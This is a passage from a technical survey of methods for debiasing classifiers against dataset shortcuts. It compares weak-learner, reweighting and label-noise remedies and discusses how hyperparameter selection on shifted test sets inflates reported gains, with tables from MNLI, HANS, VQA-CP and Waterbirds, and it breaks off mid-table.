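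Joint training can tolerate a stronger small model because the high-capacity model learns at the same time and can pick up complex patterns first. The small model's own loss has a small weight, so there is then little pressure on the small model to learn those patterns too. But when Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both models, MCE often did worse than ordinary training, and the supposedly biased model matched or beat the other model on in-distribution data. On ImageNet Animals, MCE helped when the low-capacity branch started after the first or second block of the image model, but not after the third. On MNLI, a branch from layer 3 or 6 of BERT gave no improvement, possibly because even BERT's lower layers are too powerful.

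*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) reports a similar drift in image models that extend *Learning from Failure*. When five biased models were trained alongside the main model on all the data, their average accuracy on an unbiased test set kept rising, which means they were gradually learning the task. To counter this, the paper filters out bias-conflicting examples before training the biased model. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) keeps joint training but uses the biased model to locate shortcut features in the main model's intermediate layers. It then adds noise to those features so that the main model cannot rely on them.

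## When a weak model does and does not capture the shortcut

A weak learner receives no description of the shortcut, so something else has to separate the shortcut from the task. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He et al.) argues that this takes additional information. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proves a formal version of this claim for training data that mix several sources without recording each example's source.

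### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Lin and colleagues call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, because its relation to the label is then the same in every source. For other features, that relation can vary. Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which can stand for the shape and colour of a handwritten digit:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of examples |
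|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares when two equally large sources are pooled:

- Shape is invariant and matches the label 75% of the time in both sources. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- Colour is invariant and matches the label 85% of the time in both sources. Shape matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

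An algorithm that sees only the pooled inputs and labels learns the same thing in both cases, so it relies on the wrong feature in at least one of them. More data would not help, because the two processes produce the same distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that, for each distribution in a general class, a different process generates the same data with different invariant features.

Recording each example's source would settle the question here by showing which match rate changes. Lin and colleagues prove that a related variable, such as the time or place of collection, can also be enough under certain conditions. Without such a variable, a method has to rely on an assumption. Lin and colleagues list the methods of Nam and colleagues and of Sanh and colleagues among those that assume the first model relies mostly on the shortcut.

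### Easier to learn than the task

Weak-learner methods assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, instead of requiring it to be specified in advance. This assumption combines two claims, that harmful shortcuts are easy to learn and that whatever is easy to learn is a shortcut.

There is a good argument for the first claim. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) points out that an easy shortcut lowers the training loss before the model has learned the task, which leaves little pressure to learn it. If the task is easier than the shortcut, the model learns the task first, and learning the shortcut then lowers the loss less. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) also found that models learn bias-aligned images before bias-conflicting ones, as Nam and colleagues had reported.

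That argument does not support the second claim, because real tasks have easy parts too. For example, "not" often does make a hypothesis contradict its premise. Weak-learner methods need both claims to hold. If a harmful shortcut is hard to learn, the weak learner misses it and the main model still uses it. If an easy feature is valid, the weak learner captures it and training makes the main model rely less on it.

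### When the weak learner learns part of the task

When Sanh and colleagues experimented with larger weak learners, accuracy on MNLI fell below chance with the largest one. One possible remedy is to choose the weak learner's size more carefully. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one size works for every shortcut.

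Each biased model was trained only on examples with a particular shortcut, then used in a product of experts with BERT-base. Each shortcut has a challenge set of examples on which it gives the wrong label. The overlap set contains MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. The other two sets come from FEVER and target cues in the claim and in the evidence, respectively.

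| Biased model | MNLI, in-distribution | Overlap set | Claim set | Evidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 28.6 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| Simple classifier from earlier work | 83.5 | 38.9 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| BERT-Tiny | 80.0 | 45.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| BERT-Mini | 80.7 | 43.0 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| BERT-Small | 82.0 | 40.7 | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| BERT-Medium | 82.0 | 36.8 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| BERT-base | 82.7 | 37.8 | 89.8 | 93.9 |

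The smallest BERT model worked best for overlap and evidence cues and the largest for claim cues, though many of the differences are small and each result averages only three runs. BERT-Medium did not cause the collapse that Sanh and colleagues saw, probably because the training data was restricted. If so, size alone does not determine what a biased model learns.

This remedy requires knowing the shortcut to select the biased model's training examples and to compare sizes on the challenge set. It also does not always improve results. Zhao and colleagues combined the best biased models for each task and raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 59.9% with the earlier classifier to 69.1%. On HANS, the combination matched confidence regularisation in their runs at 70.6%, but it scored about three points lower on MNLI. Including a biased model for negation sometimes lowered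 the HANS score, because HANS does not contain that shortcut.

Utama and colleagues' stopping rule selects a confident weak learner, but PoE needs accurate probabilities. Xiong and colleagues tested whether calibration after training can correct an under-trained weak learner's probabilities. Their simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the weak learner's logits by a number $T$, chosen to minimise cross-entropy.

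Suppose a weak learner gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95 and two others 0.025 each, but is right only 65% of the time. A temperature of $T=2.8$ lowers its confidence to 0.65, which matches its accuracy. Reweighting then gives a weight of 0.35 to examples it gets right and 0.82 to those it gets wrong. This still separates them well, so the weak learner can be useful without being overconfident.

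Xiong and colleagues got their best results from Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities. With PoE, it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS. The HANS gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the uncalibrated runs, 2.4 points, so the benefit is clearer on MNLI, the original distribution. Calibration did not help learned-mixin on HANS, and its results for image classification were inconsistent. They suspect that image labels are less ambiguous, which their theory predicts would make the effect smaller.

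Calibration cannot remove valid evidence from the weak learner's predictions. If the weak learner has learned part of the task, its calibrated probabilities still reflect that part, and PoE still discourages the main model from learning it.

A more direct remedy would measure the difficulty of the shortcut separately from the difficulty of the real features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, find that widely used scores for selecting training examples depend largely on spurious features. An example can thus look easy because the shortcut works, even if the task itself is hard on it. They score the two difficulties separately and select informative examples both with and without the shortcut. They report that ordinary training on as little as 10% of the data, selected this way, outperforms leading debiasing methods.

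### When the task is simple or the shortcut is complex

Lin and colleagues turned their example into an experiment with two datasets of coloured digits. In one, the label depends on shape and colour is the shortcut. In the other, the roles are reversed. In both test sets, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. They also tested two methods not described above. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is given the source of each example and learns features on which a single classifier is optimal in every source. EIIL is not given the sources, so it infers them from the predictions of an ordinary model and then applies invariant learning.

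| Training | Test accuracy when colour is the shortcut | Test accuracy when shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with known sources | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Invariant feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL shows the risk most clearly. It matched IRM without using source labels when the easy feature was the shortcut, but it scored more than 60 points below ordinary training when the easy feature was the real one, because it removed that feature. LfF also lost about six points in the second case.

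LfF barely improved on ordinary training even when colour was the shortcut, which is the case it was designed for. One possible reason is that shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Shape is also wrong in a quarter of the examples where colour gives the wrong label, and giving that quarter more weight doesn't help the main model learn anything useful about shape.

The results also suggest that a shortcut harder to learn than the task can still do harm. When shape was the shortcut, the main model scored 80.1% with ordinary training, compared with 85.0% for a model trained on colour alone, so it had apparently learned some of the shape shortcut too. A harder shortcut had almost no effect in Nam and colleagues' experiment, but there colour determined the label completely, so the shortcut added no information. A weak learner that learns only the easy feature will miss a harmful shortcut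 like shape.

A stronger weak learner could capture a complex shortcut, but it would also capture more of the task. Lin and colleagues propose using additional information, as IRM does with the sources. When that is unavailable, they ask researchers to state their assumption explicitly. Somebody then has to judge whether the assumption fits the dataset, since the inputs and labels alone cannot confirm it.

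### When almost no examples conflict with the shortcut

Even a perfect biased model cannot help if every training example fits the shortcut. When there are only a few bias-conflicting examples, the main model depends on them, but *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* reports that even a small number act as noise when the biased model is learning the shortcut. To filter them out, the paper's method briefly trains a preliminary biased model and removes examples whose correct label gets a probability below a threshold from the biased model's training data. The main model can still use the removed examples.

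Jung and colleagues address the same shortage by finding the few useful examples more precisely. They use self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on an example would change if that example were left out of training:

$$\text{self-influence of } z \;\approx\; g_z^{\top} H^{-1} g_z .$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An example that resembles many others has low self-influence, because a model can predict its label from the others. Researchers usually use high self-influence to find mislabelled examples.

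When computed on fully trained models for four biased image datasets, self-influence was mostly less than 25% precise at finding bias-conflicting examples. Once a model has learned the real features of a seagull, a seagull photographed in a desert no longer stands out. Jung and colleagues therefore computed self-influence after only five epochs, using generalised cross-entropy to keep the model biased, and precision improved. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 0.5% to 5% of images bias-conflicting, precision fell as training continued, which supports measuring early.

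They then took the 100 highest-scoring examples per class, repeated this with three random initialisations and kept only the examples selected every time. Fine-tuning a biased model with this small set reduced its bias, including when another method had already debiased it.

Finding the examples may still not be enough. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that a very small group may not represent its own true distribution. Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a shortcut for classifying birds, has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Even if a weak model found all 56, the debiased model could learn details specific to those photographs.

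One method trains for the worst case within a set distance of each group's data, where the distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. The distance for the 56 waterbirds on land is therefore about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method requires group labels, so it cannot be used when the shortcut is unknown.

### When wrong labels look like exceptions to the shortcut

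A mislabelled example often contradicts the shortcut only because its label is wrong. As an illustration, suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and two possible labels, 2% of the examples are mislabelled, and a weak learner follows the shortcut exactly. Whether an example is aligned with the shortcut or conflicts with it depends on its true label, and both kinds are equally likely to be mislabelled.

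| Share aligned with the shortcut | Errors from conflicting examples with correct labels | Errors from aligned examples with wrong labels | Share of errors due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 99% | 98 | 198 | 67% |

The remaining wrong labels belong to conflicting examples, where the wrong label agrees with the shortcut, so the weak learner's prediction counts as correct. The number of errors on mislabelled examples hardly changes between the two rows, but the number of useful errors falls by four fifths. Under these assumptions, label noise causes most of the weak learner's errors whenever the share of conflicting examples is below the share of wrong labels. A method that gives those errors more weight then mostly trains the main model on wrong labels.

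Ahn and Yun compared LfF with ordinary training on Colored MNIST, with 1% of images bias-conflicting and 10% of labels replaced at random. LfF reached 29.9% accuracy on unbiased test data, while ordinary training reached 39.2%. On a dataset of faces in which age is a shortcut for gender, with the same noise rate, LfF scored 54.4% and ordinary training 71.4%. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors, still beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST, reaching 63.2%.

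Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem, because the denoising methods tested removed many bias-conflicting images along with nearly all the mislabelled ones. Both kinds of image are hard to learn. When bias-conflicting images were given 50 times the usual weight, denoising could remove the mislabelled images and keep the bias-conflicting ones. That test required knowing which images were bias-conflicting, but it showed that debiasing should come before denoising.

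Their method, DENEB, applies this order in three steps:

1. Train a biased model mainly on examples with low loss, which are likely to be bias-aligned and correctly labelled.
2. Sample each example in proportion to the entropy of the biased model's prediction, which measures how uncertain it is.
3. Train the main model on these samples with a denoising method.

The entropy does not depend on the given label. A typical bias-aligned image gets a confident prediction even if its label is wrong, so it gets little weight. DENEB scored 91.8% on the Colored MNIST test and 75.2% on the faces. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, with the same shares of conflicting and noisy examples, it scored 26.1%, barely above the 25.4% from ordinary training.

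Entropy would not identify the conflicting examples in the illustration above, because a model that follows the shortcut exactly is as confident on them as on the others. DENEB needs a biased model that becomes uncertain when the shortcut and the real features disagree, so the model must have learned something about the real features. The biased model that best detects conflicting examples by entropy may therefore not be the best one for PoE.

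*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for bias-conflicting examples after training has finished, by blurring each training image and checking whether the model's prediction changes. The idea is that the model classifies most images with a shared rule but memorises the exceptions, which makes its predictions on them more fragile. On Waterbirds, the method flagged 70.4% of the bias-conflicting images, but only 36.6% of the flagged images were bias-conflicting.

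Balancing the training data with these flags raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. Kumar argues that false positives do little harm, since they only give extra weight to ordinary images. That holds if those images are labelled correctly, but a model also has to memorise mislabelled images, so the test could flag them too. Kumar did not add label noise to test this, and the results come from one dataset and one random seed.

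Knowing the shortcut does not protect against label noise either. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped training labels in Waterbirds. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy. AFR gives more weight to examples with a high loss. KNN-RAD corrects labels using similar examples, as do Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. POTER is Jo and colleagues' own method.

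| Method | Group labels used | No added noise | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 |
| AFR | Validation | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | Validation | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 |

With 30% of labels flipped, Group DRO lost 38 points, slightly more than AFR's 35, even though it has a group label for every training image. Wrong labels also raise the worst-group loss Group DRO minimises.

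POTER compares each training image with correctly labelled validation images from the bias-conflicting groups and gives more weight to images that resemble them, rather than using the loss to select examples. A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it looks different from the real waterbirds on land in the validation set. This also worked when Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups. At 60% noise in those groups, POTER had a worst-group accuracy of 78.3% on Waterbirds, while KNN-RAD fell to 7.5%, probably because most of the similar examples it relied on also had wrong labels.

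*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports similar robustness with up to 40% of labels flipped in the data it reweights. Its method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight near zero. Like POTER, the method needs a separate set of examples with correct class and group labels. The most robust remedies for label noise therefore require someone to identify the shortcut first. The POTER paper leaves open what happens when a group is missing from the validation data.

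## Choosing settings without looking at the shifted test data

Many methods that train without group labels still use them for validation. Labels used only for model selection never enter the training loss, but they influence which trained version a researcher keeps. AFR, for example, came within three points of group DRO on the version of Waterbirds without added label noise when it used group labels for validation.

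Using the shifted test data to pick one of 16 trained versions reveals at most four bits about that data. Those few bits can be enough to fit a method to its test set, because the versions usually differ in the settings that determine how strongly training counteracts the shortcut, such as the weight of a penalty or the point at which the weak learner stops. Choosing on in-distribution data often favors a version that still relies on the shortcut, because the shortcut works there.

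### What the developers of each method tuned on

| Method | Data used to choose settings | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| PoE, reweighting and learned-mixin with a hand-built biased model | None | Standard settings, no early stopping |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | OOD test set | Strength of the penalty |
| Mixed Capacity Ensembling (MCE) | OOD development sets | One loss weight, $w=0.2$, for all tasks |
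| Hand-built models compared with MCE | OOD development sets | Strength of the entropy penalty, separately for each task |
| Under-trained weak learner (Utama and colleagues) | Training data | Sample size and number of epochs |
| PoE with TinyBERT | No stated rule | The same loss weights for all tasks |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No stated rule | $r=0.7$, from earlier work |

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark and colleagues tuned the entropy penalty on the test set, as earlier work on VQA-CP had done, and called this an important caveat. They would have preferred to tune on a development set with a related but not identical shift, but none of their datasets had one.

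For MCE, Clark and colleagues set aside separate OOD development sets, including 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 VQA-CP test questions. These sets have the same shift as the test sets, so the researchers tried to limit the advantage of tuning on them by using a single value, $w = 0.2$, for every task. Tuning $w$ for each task would have gained less than one point on any of them, although the best values ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. MCE is therefore not very sensitive to this setting, but the experiment does not show that someone without shifted data would have chosen 0.2.

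HANS provides a stricter test because they did not tune on it. They reused the settings from MNLI Hard, which targets a different shortcut, and accuracy on HANS rose from 61.0% to 64.4%. The adversarial alternative to MCE's conditional independence was much harder to transfer. They found no setting that worked across tasks and had to tune it for each one.

Sanh and colleagues give no rule for choosing the settings behind their main results. They used the same loss weights for NLI, question answering and fact verification, which limits how closely they could have fitted the method to any one test. However, they also plotted HANS accuracy against the size of the weak learner and the weight of the cross-entropy term, and a reader who picks a setting from those plots is using HANS for model selection.

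In a separate experiment, they trained on SNLI, tested on other NLI datasets and chose the cross-entropy weight on each target's development set. Even with this tuning, the mixture scored 53.3% on the GLUE diagnostic set, compared with 55.3% for ordinary training.

### How VQA-CP rewarded knowledge of its construction

VQA-CP shows how far such choices can distort a benchmark. Because of how its designers split the data, an answer that is common for a question type in training tends to be rare in the test, and the two distributions are roughly inverses of each other. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* finds three faults in how researchers used the dataset:

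- Most methods rely on knowing how the split was made. Some use the question type directly, and others learn to avoid the answers that were common in training.
- The dataset has no official validation set, so most researchers chose settings and stopping points on the OOD test set.
- Researchers usually measured in-distribution accuracy by retraining the method on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced. A method that works by inverting the answer distribution has little to invert there, so the retrained copy hides the damage.

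To measure these effects, the paper held out 8,000 training questions as an in-distribution test for the same trained model. It then tested several deliberately simple baselines. Two ignore the image: one draws a random answer according to how often each answer occurred in training for that question type, and the other inverts those frequencies. A third takes an ordinary model and excludes its top answer. The fourth, a random-image regulariser, is closer to published methods. It pairs questions with unrelated images and applies a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, when the model gives the correct answer anyway.

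| Method | In-distribution | OOD, all questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Random answers | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random-image regulariser, $\lambda=5$ | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
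| Random-image regulariser, $\lambda=12$ | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Learned-mixin | – | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | – | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Inverted random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It fails on the remaining questions because they have too many possible answers. But a simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time, so guessing could answer the yes/no and number questions and a trained model could answer the rest. With the best regulariser for the remaining questions, this would score about 58% overall, more than any method in the table.

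Selecting the regulariser's $\lambda$ by overall OOD accuracy on the test set favours 12 over 5, but the higher value improves accuracy only on yes/no and number questions and loses 1.8 points on the others. The higher value also lowers in-distribution accuracy by 10.5 points compared with ordinary training, though retraining on VQA v2 makes that loss appear to be 2.7 points.

The entropy penalty fits the same pattern. It raised learned-mixin's overall score by about three points, and more than three quarters of that gain came from number questions, which make up about 15% of the test set. The setting that Clark and colleagues chose on the test set therefore mostly helped with questions on which inverted guessing also scores well. The listed in-distribution scores are 63.3% without the penalty and 56.4% with it, but they come from copies retrained on VQA v2, so the penalty may lower the in-distribution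 score by more than these figures show.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends testing the same trained model on both distributions and analysing only the "other" questions, where guessing does not work. On those questions, the regulariser gained at most 2.0 points over ordinary training. Three earlier methods, all developed by researchers who also worked on this paper, gained between 1.4 and 4.7 points over their own baselines. These gains are much smaller than the overall scores suggest, but they are better evidence that a model has learned to use the image.

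### Just Train Twice with and without group labels for tuning

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured how much an unknown-bias method depends on the labels used to tune it. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train an identification model $f_{\text{id}}$ in the ordinary way for $T$ epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
2. Train a new model from the start, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

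The second model minimises

$$J = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y), \qquad E=\{(x,y): f_{\text{id}}(x)\neq y\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Neither stage uses group labels. Liu and colleagues used them to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and the stopping point of the second model, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

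With this tuning, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Averaged over these and two text datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. A second selection used average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of training examples that currently has the highest loss.

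| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels for tuning, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and LfF lost even more. All three methods then scored below the ordinary models, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. This comparison is unfair to the three methods because Liu and colleagues had still tuned the ordinary models on worst-group accuracy. The ordinary models would probably also have scored lower if tuned on average accuracy. Still, the three methods lost most of their advantage once they were tuned without group labels.

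The Waterbirds validation set splits each class of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so a plain average over it would favour models that ignore the background. But Liu and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 97.3% for ordinary training. The test set is split the same way, and a plain average of the group accuracies could not produce that figure. An average weighted by each group's share of the training data matches it. If they weighted the validation average in the same way, their "tuned on average" results show what a developer with only in-distribution data could expect.

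The number of epochs $T$ used to train the identification model matters because it determines which groups the error set contains. A model trained too briefly makes errors in every group, while one trained too long fits the exceptions as well and makes few errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. The search covered only 40, 50 and 60 epochs, so the candidates already reflected some knowledge of what works.

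With the chosen $T$, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends mainly on how many images in the error set come from each group, rather than which images they are, and tuning on worst-group accuracy adjusts these counts.

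The right mix can also include extra weight on examples that fit the shortcut. Waterbirds on water fit it but belong to the rarer class, and JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set. Worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% when extra weight went to all bias-conflicting images, identified by their true group labels. A developer who knew the shortcut but did not measure accuracy for each group could easily choose the wrong mix.

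Tuning can work with a small number of group-labeled images. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9%, although it fell to 76.0% with half that number. On CelebA, 993 images were enough for 82.2%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must be aware of the shortcut and define the groups accordingly, so JTT is an unknown-bias method only during training.

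Default settings do not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues also tuned LfF's exponent $r$, which its developers had fixed at 0.7. The best value was 0.5 on both image datasets, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. At 0.00001, generalised cross-entropy is almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss no longer helps keep the biased model biased.

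### A score that balances aligned and conflicting examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, propose a selection criterion that works with a validation set drawn at random from the training data. Their Align-Conflict (AC) score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on bias-aligned examples, $a$, and on bias-conflicting examples, $c$:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

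Suppose 95% of the validation images are bias-aligned. One model gets 99% of the aligned images and 40% of the conflicting images right, and another gets 94% and 75%. The first has the higher average accuracy (96% against 93%), but the second has the higher AC score (0.83 against 0.57), because a harmonic mean stays low if either accuracy is low.

They trained eight debiasing methods and an ordinary model on datasets with different shares of bias-conflicting images, then used each criterion to select settings and checkpoints. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify faces by age, and gender is the shortcut. Each cell gives the mean over the nine models, first when selected by average accuracy and then when selected by AC score.

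| Dataset | Conflicting share in training | Unbiased test set | Its conflicting images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 32.0 / 41.3 | 24.3 / 35.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 45.6 / 55.6 | 39.5 / 51.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.3 / 81.5 | 79.4 / 79.6 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 74.4 / 74.3 | 51.1 / 51.3 |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 86.4 / 87.1 | 76.2 / 79.1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 60.8 / 66.4 | 33.3 / 52.1 |
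| Waterbirds | 5% | 66.3 / 72.6 | 42.8 / 61.1 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 76.6 / 78.1 | 65.1 / 69.9 |

The AC score helped most on Waterbirds and on the versions of Colored MNIST with at most 2% conflicting images. Elsewhere, it changed mean accuracy on the unbiased test sets by less than one point. Lee and colleagues did not compare the score with selection on an unbiased validation set, so these results do not show how much of the possible gain it recovers.

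The criterion does not need a balanced validation set, which would take scarce bias-conflicting images away from training. Someone must still know the shortcut to label each validation image as aligned or conflicting. Random sampling also leaves few conflicting images in the validation set. If 0.5% of the images are conflicting, a validation set of 1,000 contains about five, so a single prediction changes $c$ by 20 points.

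### Nine models under the same selection rule

The same study compares the nine models, using the AC score as the selection rule for all of them. Five of the methods use bias labels or a description of the kind of shortcut during training, while LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble use neither. DisEnt creates new bias-conflicting examples by recombining features, and BiasEnsemble comes from *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test data for ordinary training and for the best method in each group.

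| Dataset | Conflicting share in training | Ordinary training | Best of five known-bias methods | Best of three unknown-bias methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 34.6 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.6 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 73.1 |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 89.4 | 91.9 | 85.1 |
| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.5 | 96.4 | 91.0 |
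| Waterbirds | 0.5% | 64.2 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.2 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.2 | 79.7 | 78.0 |

Choosing the best method after seeing the test results inflates the results of both groups, and those of the known-bias group more, because it has five candidates. The unknown-bias methods had a clear advantage only on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is an artificial colour that is very easy to learn. On the other two datasets, knowing the shortcut helped more. No single method was best on all three datasets.

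With 20% conflicting images, all three unknown-bias methods did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. The data were still biased, as the ordinary model's accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on aligned than on conflicting images. Earlier studies had mostly tested these methods with at most 5% conflicting images and would have missed this.

Sometimes the best option is not to debias, but a developer who compares only settings of one debiasing method may never consider it. JTT includes ordinary training as a special case, with $\lambda_{\text{up}}=1$. For other methods, the developer has to add a model trained without debiasing to the candidates.

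The architecture of the biased model also has to be chosen. When Lee and colleagues replaced LfF's biased model, a convolutional ResNet18, with a simple three-layer network, the main model's accuracy on BFFHQ rose from 73.4% to 80.5%. The smaller biased model had a larger gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy on the validation set, 39 points instead of 25. One could use this gap to choose a biased model before training the main one, but measuring it requires the same labels as the AC score.

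### Selection from in-distribution accuracy alone

A rule that needs no labels for the shortcut has to use in-distribution data. Utama and colleagues' stopping rule uses the weak learner's accuracy and confidence on such data. Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *BLIND*, apply a rule to the main model instead, choosing the strongest debiasing setting that keeps 97% of the original accuracy. Using this rule means accepting a small loss of in-distribution accuracy and assuming that, within that limit, stronger debiasing is better.

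The table gives an idea of how the 97% threshold would work for other methods, using published scores from three of the papers above.

| Method and data | Share of original accuracy kept | Allowed by the rule | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-image regulariser, $\lambda=3$, "other" questions | 97.4% | Yes | 47.8 |
| Random-image regulariser, $\lambda=4$, "other" questions | 96.2% | No | 48.0 |
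| PoE with TinyBERT, MNLI | 96.2% | No | 68.8 on HANS |
| The same with added cross-entropy, MNLI | 98.6% | Yes | 67.9 on HANS |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 95.9% | No | 86.7 for the worst group |
| JTT, CelebA | 92.1% | No | 81.1 for the worst group |

For the regulariser, the rule would choose $\lambda=3$ and recover 1.8 of the 2.0 points available over ordinary training. This slightly overstates the rule's performance, because the paper had already chosen the stopping epoch on the test set. On HANS, the rule would choose the version with added cross-entropy and recover 5.5 of the 6.3 available points. It would also reject the collapsed main model that Sanh and colleagues obtained with BERT-Medium as the weak learner, because that model scored only 28% on MNLI.

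For JTT, though, the threshold excludes the settings that gave its best results on both image datasets. A looser threshold would allow them, but a developer without shifted data cannot know whether the extra loss of accuracy is worthwhile. The right threshold depends on how much of the original accuracy came from the shortcut. In the planted Indicator experiment, a model trained without the shortcut had only 91% of the accuracy of one that used it, so a 97% threshold would have ruled out a perfectly debiased model.

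## How published gains depend on the baseline and the test set

A gain is the difference between two scores, and published comparisons often take those scores from different papers. Utama and colleagues conclude that weak learners improve challenge-set scores as much as hand-built biased models do. With PoE, BERT scored 67.9% on HANS when the biased model was a hand-built overlap model and 68.5% when it was an under-trained copy of BERT. Utama and colleagues measured the 68.5% themselves but copied the 67.9% from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. All the known-bias scores for MNLI and FEVER in their table come from earlier papers, but they calculate every gain in the table against their own ordinary BERT, which scored 61.5% on HANS.

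### HANS with each method's own baseline

Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 62.4% on HANS, so their PoE model gained 5.5 points, not the 6.4 in the later table. The table below gives each gain over the ordinary BERT in the same paper. The last column gives the change in MNLI accuracy, calculated the same way.

| Objective and biased model | Ordinary BERT on HANS | Debiased | Gain | Change on MNLI |
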